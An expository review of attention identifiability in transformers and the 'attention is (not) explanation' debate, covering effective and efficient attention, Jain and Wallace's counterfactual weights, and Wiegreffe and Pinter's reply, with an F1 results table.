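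Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that different attention weights can give the same output in any head when the text is long enough. If value vectors have d_v entries, matching an output imposes at most d_v conditions on the weights, and they must also sum to one. With n tokens, the weights can therefore vary in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without changing the output. In BERT, where d_v is 64, a text of 128 tokens gives at least 63 such directions. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

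So the weighted sum can lose information that the weights contain. An interaction can be fully identifiable from the map and still have no effect on the head's output.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, removing that part eliminated the peak of attention on a separator token, which suggests that the peak didn't affect the output. Effective attention can contain negative numbers, and its rows need not sum to one.

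Effective attention also doesn't show which keys supplied the output. Suppose three keys have values of 0, 1 and 2, and a head that puts practically all its weight on the second key outputs 1. Its effective attention is 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the third key appears twice as important as the second. Every set of weights that outputs 1 has this same effective attention.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, responded with a variant called efficient attention, which keeps the sum of each row at one. Any two sets of weights that give the same head output have the same efficient attention. They conclude that this restores identifiability, and therefore the value of attention as an explanation. The algebra for identifiability is correct, but efficient attention is a projection of the original weights, and only the projection is identified. In the example, every set of weights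 with an output of 1 becomes one third for each key, including the set that puts almost all the weight on the second key.

They also claim incorrectly that efficient attention is always a probability distribution. With the same values, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The proof's step from n keys to n + 1 is wrong because it treats the first n weights as if they still summed to one.

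The experiments used text classifiers with an attention layer, not transformers. Replacing the weights with efficient attention hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra implies. Starting from very different weights changed the predictions more. This shows that attention affected the output in those classifiers, but it doesn't establish that the projected weights show which words the model used.

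A stronger objection comes from *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), which points out that Brunner and colleagues treat the weights as free numbers, although a head computes them from queries and keys. If the keys are fixed and have 64 entries, the head can change its weights only by adjusting the 64 entries of the query, however long the text is. Matching an output with 64 entries generally fixes all of them. The head therefore could not produce many of the alternative weights with its own keys, even though they are valid rows of numbers.

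### The dispute over attention as explanation

The same objection came up in a dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then use attention to combine the resulting vectors. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

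Neither condition held consistently. On classification tasks, the rank correlation between attention weights and the effect of removing each word averaged between 0.05 and 0.44. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. The paper also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In a negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones "was", but the prediction was practically the same. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words were decisive and changing the weights did change the prediction.

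Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that one explanation can be valid even if another exists.

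They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training networks with equal weights on all words. They then trained adversarial networks to make the same predictions as the originals with very different weights. Finally, they used both sets of weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

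| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights | Simpler model with original weights | Simpler model with adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

Adversarial networks existed, which supports Jain and Wallace's warning. But in three of the four tasks, the adversarial networks' weights were much less useful to the simpler model than the original weights, so the original weights contained information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. Their results are consistent with attention being a plausible explanation but give little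 support for treating it as the only faithful one.

Row constants don't affect this dispute. The two sides disagree about alternative heatmaps that have different score differences within a row, and adding a constant to every score in a row leaves those differences unchanged.

The classifiers compute a single row of weights per text. Without a second query for comparison, such a heatmap cannot separate interaction between tokens from key-only terms, which reflect a general preference for certain words. This may not matter for classification. If a network always attends to "waste" when it judges a film review, that preference can help explain the verdict even if the network doesn't relate "waste" to any other word. Supporting a claim that the network related two words would require weights from more than one query.

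In Jain and Wallace's other tasks, the query varies. In question answering it comes from the question, and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another it comes from the second sentence. Asking different questions about the same passage would therefore show how much of the attention depends on the question.

Later work suggests that the results depend on the task and the training. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), shuffling the attention weights of a newsgroup classifier lowered its score by 14 points after ordinary training and by 66 points when training also included predicting hidden words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial training failed to produce different weights for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These are the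 tasks in which the query varies, so the weights may be less free to change because they must match particular queries with particular words. The training method could also have caused the failure, and finding out whether interaction is the reason would require comparing several queries on the same text.
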